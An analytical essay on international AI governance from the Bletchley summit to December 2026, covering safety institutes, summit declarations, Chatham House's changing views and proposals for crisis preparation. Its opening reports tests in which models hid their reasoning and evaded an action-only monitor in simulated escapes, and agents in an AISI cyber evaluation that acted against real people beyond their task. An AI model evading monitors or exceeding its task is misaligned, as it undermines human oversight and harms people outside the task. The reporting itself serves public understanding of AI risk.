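AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports worrying findings about a common safeguard in which one AI model monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated environments, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods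 could not yet fully replace readable reasoning. In the technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these safeguards are weakening faster than they had expected.

In 2023, the Bletchley group on loss of control judged the AI systems of the time relatively easy to control. The new results suggest that developers would now find it harder to notice if something went wrong. They do not show that models have escaped control, since the escape tests were simulations and the researchers had asked for the behaviour.

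In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents in one of its own cybersecurity evaluations had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

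The American institute changed much more. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although CAISSI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' version of the same Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), described CAISSI as a tiny body with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research.

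American testing has continued. In July 2026 NIST (2026), the standards agency in which the institute began, published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu. The assessment compared the best Chinese and American models over time and found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack or misuse than other openly released Chinese models. Zhipu was the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, but NIST examined its model as part of a contest between the two countries.

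The White House has also asked companies to show the government powerful new models before release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported. This request is close to what Britain said the companies had accepted in 2023. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the White House finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check what the tests cover.

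### The scientific report

Bengio's team published an interim report before Seoul and the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, before Paris. Shorter updates followed that autumn. The second, part of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) series, covered the companies' safety frameworks and cited a study that found the companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They had done best on measures such as watermarking AI content and worst on securing their models against theft.

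The second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026. It found that AI was improving faster than many experts had expected, and that methods for managing the risks were improving but still insufficient. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Britain still provides the secretariat through its AI Security Institute.

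China backed this edition, but Bengio confirmed that the US, which had supported the previous one, did not. The ban on policy recommendations was not enough to keep US support. The loss matters more politically than scientifically, because the experts had full control of the content and could still draw on American research.

### What became of each commitment

The verdicts below compare the promises of 2023 and 2024 with the position in December 2026.

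| Commitment | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Build a shared scientific understanding of the risks | Kept, but weakened | The report continues with broad support, but without US backing for the 2026 edition |
| Set national policies according to risk | Kept only in a loose sense | The Declaration left governments so free that they could hardly break this promise |
| Support international research on frontier AI safety | Kept in part | Governments agreed a network in Seoul, and Britain's institute works with partners, but the US institute has stopped publishing research |
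| Build government capacity to test models | Kept in Britain, weakened in the US | AISI tests models before release; CAISSI is small, and its independence is in doubt |
| Develop shared standards for testing | Weakened | Ministers planned common guidelines in Seoul, but the Paris statement contains none |
| Propose thresholds for severe risk before Paris | Dropped from the summit agenda | The Paris statement does not mention them |
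| Publish company safety frameworks before Paris | Kept in part, often late | Twelve of 20 signatories had published one by December 2025 |
| Use future summits to act on frontier risks | Weakened | The meetings continued, but Paris gave frontier AI little attention |

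## How Chatham House's view of summits changed by 2026

In June 2024, a few weeks after the Seoul summit, Chatham House published *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa et al., 2024), the first of a planned series of papers on AI. It opens with Bronwen Maddox's foreword on the Musk interview and contains nine essays by writers from government, industry, universities and civil society.

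### The 2024 essays and the Paris podcast

In the introduction, the editor, Alex Krasodomski, argued that existing governance lacked incentives, money, coordination and wide representation, and that AI would need "new agreements, treaties and institutions". Examples included multilateral treaties on the use of AI and a research body like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Krasodomski also warned that democracies had mostly gone back to regulating technology that others built, which might leave state-backed AI to authoritarian governments.

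Elliot Jones, a guest author, credited the Bletchley and Seoul summits with the creation of safety institutes in Britain, the US, Japan and Canada. The summits probably deserve less credit for the American institute. Jones also noted that no single global body existed to promote or research safer AI. A "CERN for AI" could do so, but it would need its own computing power, secure funding and privileged access to the companies' models and training data. Companies had voluntarily offered some access, but Jones doubted that these offers would mean much without hard legal requirements.

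Krasodomski discussed the summits again on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris meeting, on Chatham House's weekly podcast, *Independent Thinking* (2025). The other guests were Birgitte Andersen of Birkbeck Business School and Tim Clement-Jones, who co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI. Maddox asked them what countries had agreed in Paris, why the UK and US had refused to sign, and what would come next. The episode's written description does not include their answers, so it does not show whether the Paris summit changed anyone's views at the institute.

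### Why the institute expected little from New Delhi

Chatham House gave its clearest written judgement on the summits in *Do AI summits work?*, an expert comment published on 18 February 2026, while delegates were meeting in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series. The comment forecast that the summit would probably not produce "any meaningful international governance agreement".

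Part of the reason was geopolitical. No global agreement could work without the US and China, which had the most powerful technology, and their companies were racing each other to improve it. Other countries were looking for partnerships that would make them less dependent on either.

The summit had also become too big. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people, and the programme covered seven broad themes, which the organisers called chakras. Safety and security had once defined the agenda but now competed with promises to speed up AI and spread it more widely. By hosting, India also wanted to win business for a technology sector threatened by automation, show off models trained on Indian data, and offer other countries an alternative to the US and China.

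The comment still credited each earlier summit after Bletchley with having "pushed the needle forward", and said an imperfect summit was better than none. But it described the summits' principles as non-binding and modest compared with how fast the technology was moving, and called a global treaty "a distant dream".

The comment proposed "splintering to scale" as an alternative. A small group of scientists, officials or civil society organisations would work on one problem, such as a technical standard or a "red line" that no AI system should cross. The group would test its solution and win other experts' trust. States that are good at building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, would then promote the solution, and larger gatherings could take it up later. The comment warned that small groups might also reproduce the power inequalities that had held back larger ones.

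There is some evidence for this approach in the summits' history. At Bletchley, the small group behind the testing agreement settled on something more specific than the Declaration, but the group did not include China. The comment's main example was the International AI Safety Report. It argued that such scientist-led work could take some of the politics out of AI risk, but the US had just declined to back the latest edition. Small meetings may produce better proposals, but the US and China still have to accept them eventually.

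### What New Delhi produced

The summit was even larger than expected. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) put the number of participants at 600,000 in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*. According to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank IAPS, delegates came from more than 100 countries and more than 20 heads of state attended. The heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also attended.

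The main text was the New Delhi Declaration. In *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026), Research ICT Africa counted 88 signatory nations, most from the Global South. It said they had committed to frameworks for "sovereign" AI systems that can work together across borders, and for shared digital public infrastructure. The US endorsed the declaration, a year after it had refused to sign that summit's declaration in Paris.

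The forecast held on its main point. Two weeks after the summit, DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) still considered it unclear whether the principles would become enforceable standards, and expected UN talks that summer to decide the question. The US endorsement is harder to fit into the comment's account, because the comment had called US support essential and India obtained it at one of the most crowded meetings in the series. But the US endorsed a text without enforceable duties, which is the kind of agreement the comment had considered too weak. The forecast's accuracy also depends on what counts as "meaningful", since someone who mainly wanted the US back in the process could fairly describe the result that way.

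The comment had also reported fears that the summit would sideline civil society. Alanoca and Okolo recorded the same criticism afterwards, including complaints that the organisers had physically excluded civil society groups. But they also saw a real shift towards a less Western agenda that gave more weight to middle powers, states with some influence over AI but far less capacity than the US or China.

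At a summit session, Bella Wilkinson, a research fellow at Chatham House, called universal consensus on AI governance a "no-go" in the current climate, according to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution*. The following month, she and three colleagues published a paper on what might break the deadlock.

### The argument that progress may need a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) names four barriers to a global agreement. The most important is the rivalry between the US and China. The US sees no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China will not let outsiders inspect its models or how it trains them. International institutions are also weak, partly because the US has withdrawn from several and partly because the UN's search for consensus tends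 to weaken its texts.

The third barrier is money. The paper cited an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, while the EU had set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Governments therefore often have to rely on what the companies tell them. Finally, people increasingly disagree about which evidence and experts to trust, and governments are unlikely to agree on rules for a risk if they cannot agree how large it is.

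The paper argued that "better-designed summits or clearer sets of principles" could not remove these barriers. It said rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore, for example after AI failures freeze financial markets or people lose control of a system. Such a shock focuses attention, forces quick decisions and weakens those who would normally block them. The opportunity is brief because attention moves on and the old interests recover.

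They drew on three earlier crises:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08.** All the major economies suffered at once, and experts understood how the damage spread. Central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. The G20 became the main forum for economic policy, and governments created the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Poorer countries had little say in any of this.
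- **WannaCry.** In May 2017 this ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Companies and the new National Cyber Security Centre shared information informally, and a researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain. Britain later centralised its response to cyber crises, but the attack led to very little international governance.
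- **COVID-19.** The pandemic officially killed more than 7 million people, and estimates of the full toll start at about 19 million. Governments argued over its origins, competed for vaccines and mostly acted alone. The World Health Organization could not enforce a common response, and the pandemic left little lasting international machinery for similar threats.

The paper concluded from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear and it hurts all the major powers about equally. It also helps if the crisis strikes a field where people already trust the experts and institutions are ready to coordinate.

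Most of the paper's recommendations are therefore about preparation. Governments should draft treaties in advance, with agreed red lines and separate parts that they can adapt to whatever happens. AI safety institutes should have formal duties in a crisis and the money to carry them out, and governments should define in advance when emergency powers begin, with courts able to review their use. The paper also calls for direct lines between rival governments, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and for international teams of experts who can respond quickly. Companies should build in ways to shut down their systems. Poorer countries should get help with their own preparations, so that others do not impose new rules on them.

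### How much three crises can prove

Only one of the three cases produced strong new international rules. WannaCry mainly changed British institutions. It helped clarify that states should not attack hospitals, but the paper notes that a UN group had developed the relevant norms in 2015, two years before the attack. COVID-19 is a case of failure. The paper uses these cases partly because governments had responded so differently, so one success in three is not an estimate of how often crises help.

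The cases are more useful for comparing good and bad conditions, but three are too few even for that. The financial crisis had all the favourable conditions at once, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. It might have been enough that finance ministries already knew each other and that every major economy was losing money.

Supporting the claim that rapid progress may need a crisis would require showing that attempts to agree rules in calm periods usually failed, but all three case studies begin with a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues mention one possible counterexample. American officials had drafted a plan to phase down HFCs, a group of industrial chemicals, years before governments adopted it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016, and the paper describes no disaster that led to its adoption. The institute's 2024 collection includes another, the Council of Europe's binding treaty on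 AI, human rights and democracy, which was developed without an AI catastrophe to prompt it. Neither agreement limits a technology that the US and China both see as decisive for their security, so the claim may still be right about frontier AI.

An AI crisis could easily be more like COVID-19 than like the banking crash. If an AI model helped someone make a pathogen, governments might argue for months about whose model it was and whether it had made a difference. Beijing might see an accident at an American company as an American problem, or even an opportunity. Crises with disputed causes and uneven harm are the least likely to bring governments together, according to Chatham House's own analysis.

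The plan for preparing also faces some of the barriers it is meant to avoid. Governments would have to agree on the main duties in a draft treaty while still deadlocked over such duties. The paper argues that talks are easier when nobody has to sign anything yet, which is plausible and has some support from the Kigali draft. A more practical difficulty is that the plan relies heavily on the international network of safety institutes, whose American member is now weak.

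The paper calls its approach "explicitly second-best", expresses no wish for a crisis, and acknowledges that crises "have not reliably produced good governance". It claims only that crises often produce governance of some kind, and that those who prepare have a better chance of shaping it. This modest version of the argument withstands most of the objections, since draft agreements and working hotlines would be useful even without a crisis.

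### What had changed since October 2023

The change in tone since Bletchley partly reflects events. By March 2026 the US had turned away from much of the process it had helped to build, and the summits had become far larger and less concerned with safety. An author whose views on how diplomacy works had not changed would still have expected less from a summit in 2026.

Chatham House's argument changed less than the titles of its publications suggest. Even before Bletchley, its experts expected no binding rules from a summit and hoped for an independent scientific body.

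Chatham House did change its view of how international cooperation on AI would progress. The October 2023 comment expressed the hope that one summit would lead to another and that governments would gradually build something stronger. By 2026 the institute thought small groups would have to act first, and that large agreements might have to wait for a shock. In 2023 it treated the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model for an AI regulator, whereas the 2026 paper uses the agency to help explain why governments could agree on nuclear safety after the Chernobyl disaster, since they already had a place to negotiate.

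Some of the difference may also come from a change of authors. Olivia O'Sullivan of the UK in the World Programme was the main commentator in 2023, while the 2026 paper came from the Digital Society Programme. The paper carries a notice that Chatham House "does not express opinions of its own" and that its authors are responsible for theirs. Krasodomski is the clearest link between the periods. The 2024 introduction said that AI needed new treaties, and two years later Krasodomski and three co-authors argued that such treaties were close to impossible under current conditions. These positions are compatible, because the world can need treaties that governments will not accept.

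### The UN dialogue and the road to Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The meeting drew on a preliminary report by the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the kind of scientist-led body hoped for in the February comment. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), published a month later, highlighted the panel's finding that there were more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, largely voluntary and concentrated in companies.

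The meeting led to a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing efforts without creating a global regulator. Small coalitions might pool computing power or agree on standards for tasks such as detecting deepfakes. Costa Rica suggested a minimum level of compatibility between national systems by 2027, which could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and a common way to report incidents. A developer in a poorer country could then show that it met several countries' rules without paying for separate certification in each.

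This is close to "splintering to scale" in practice. According to the comment, the approach cannot bind the US or China, and it could fragment the rules further if governments handle it badly. It might be very useful to countries that use AI built elsewhere, but it would not stop a frontier company from training a dangerous model.

The next summit in the Bletchley series will also take place in Geneva, in 2027, separately from the UN dialogue. Much of the published discussion so far is about who will take part. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* called for an open process based on human rights, with civil society helping to set the agenda. Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* focused more on assurance, the ways outsiders can check that an AI system does what its developer claims. Progress on assurance would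 bring the series back to something like the testing work of 2023.

### Evidence from late 2026

Some events since March suggest that governments can act on frontier AI before a global crisis. In June the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), and Mythos later returned in a limited form with new safeguards. The March paper had stressed how little power governments have over the companies, but this episode shows that at least one government has a good deal of power when it chooses to use it. By September, however, the US still had no mandatory national framework.

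In November, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the risks of AI, and OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to their systems' capabilities. Neither was binding, but they came from China and a leading American company, two of the places where, according to the March paper, the reasons not to hold back were strongest.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November, telling a parliamentary committee that countries must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI, as the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that he wanted the G20 to reach a deal in 2027. It also reported evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry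 the week before.

The attack gives the crisis argument some support, since Prime Minister Burnham called for international action within days of it. But it was a national incident, far smaller than WannaCry. Britain's AI Security Institute had also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations", and Burnham may have been responding to the warnings as much as to the attack. If the G20 reached a serious agreement in 2027 without a larger disaster first, that would count against the claim that rapid progress needs a crisis.

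Chatham House's writers are again asking what Britain should do, much as they did in 2023. In September, Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, urged readers to take a warning from Anthropic seriously, but not to let it be used as a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. In October, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026) argued that Britain should help middle powers cooperate. In December, Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argued that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, provided it brought the US and China on board.
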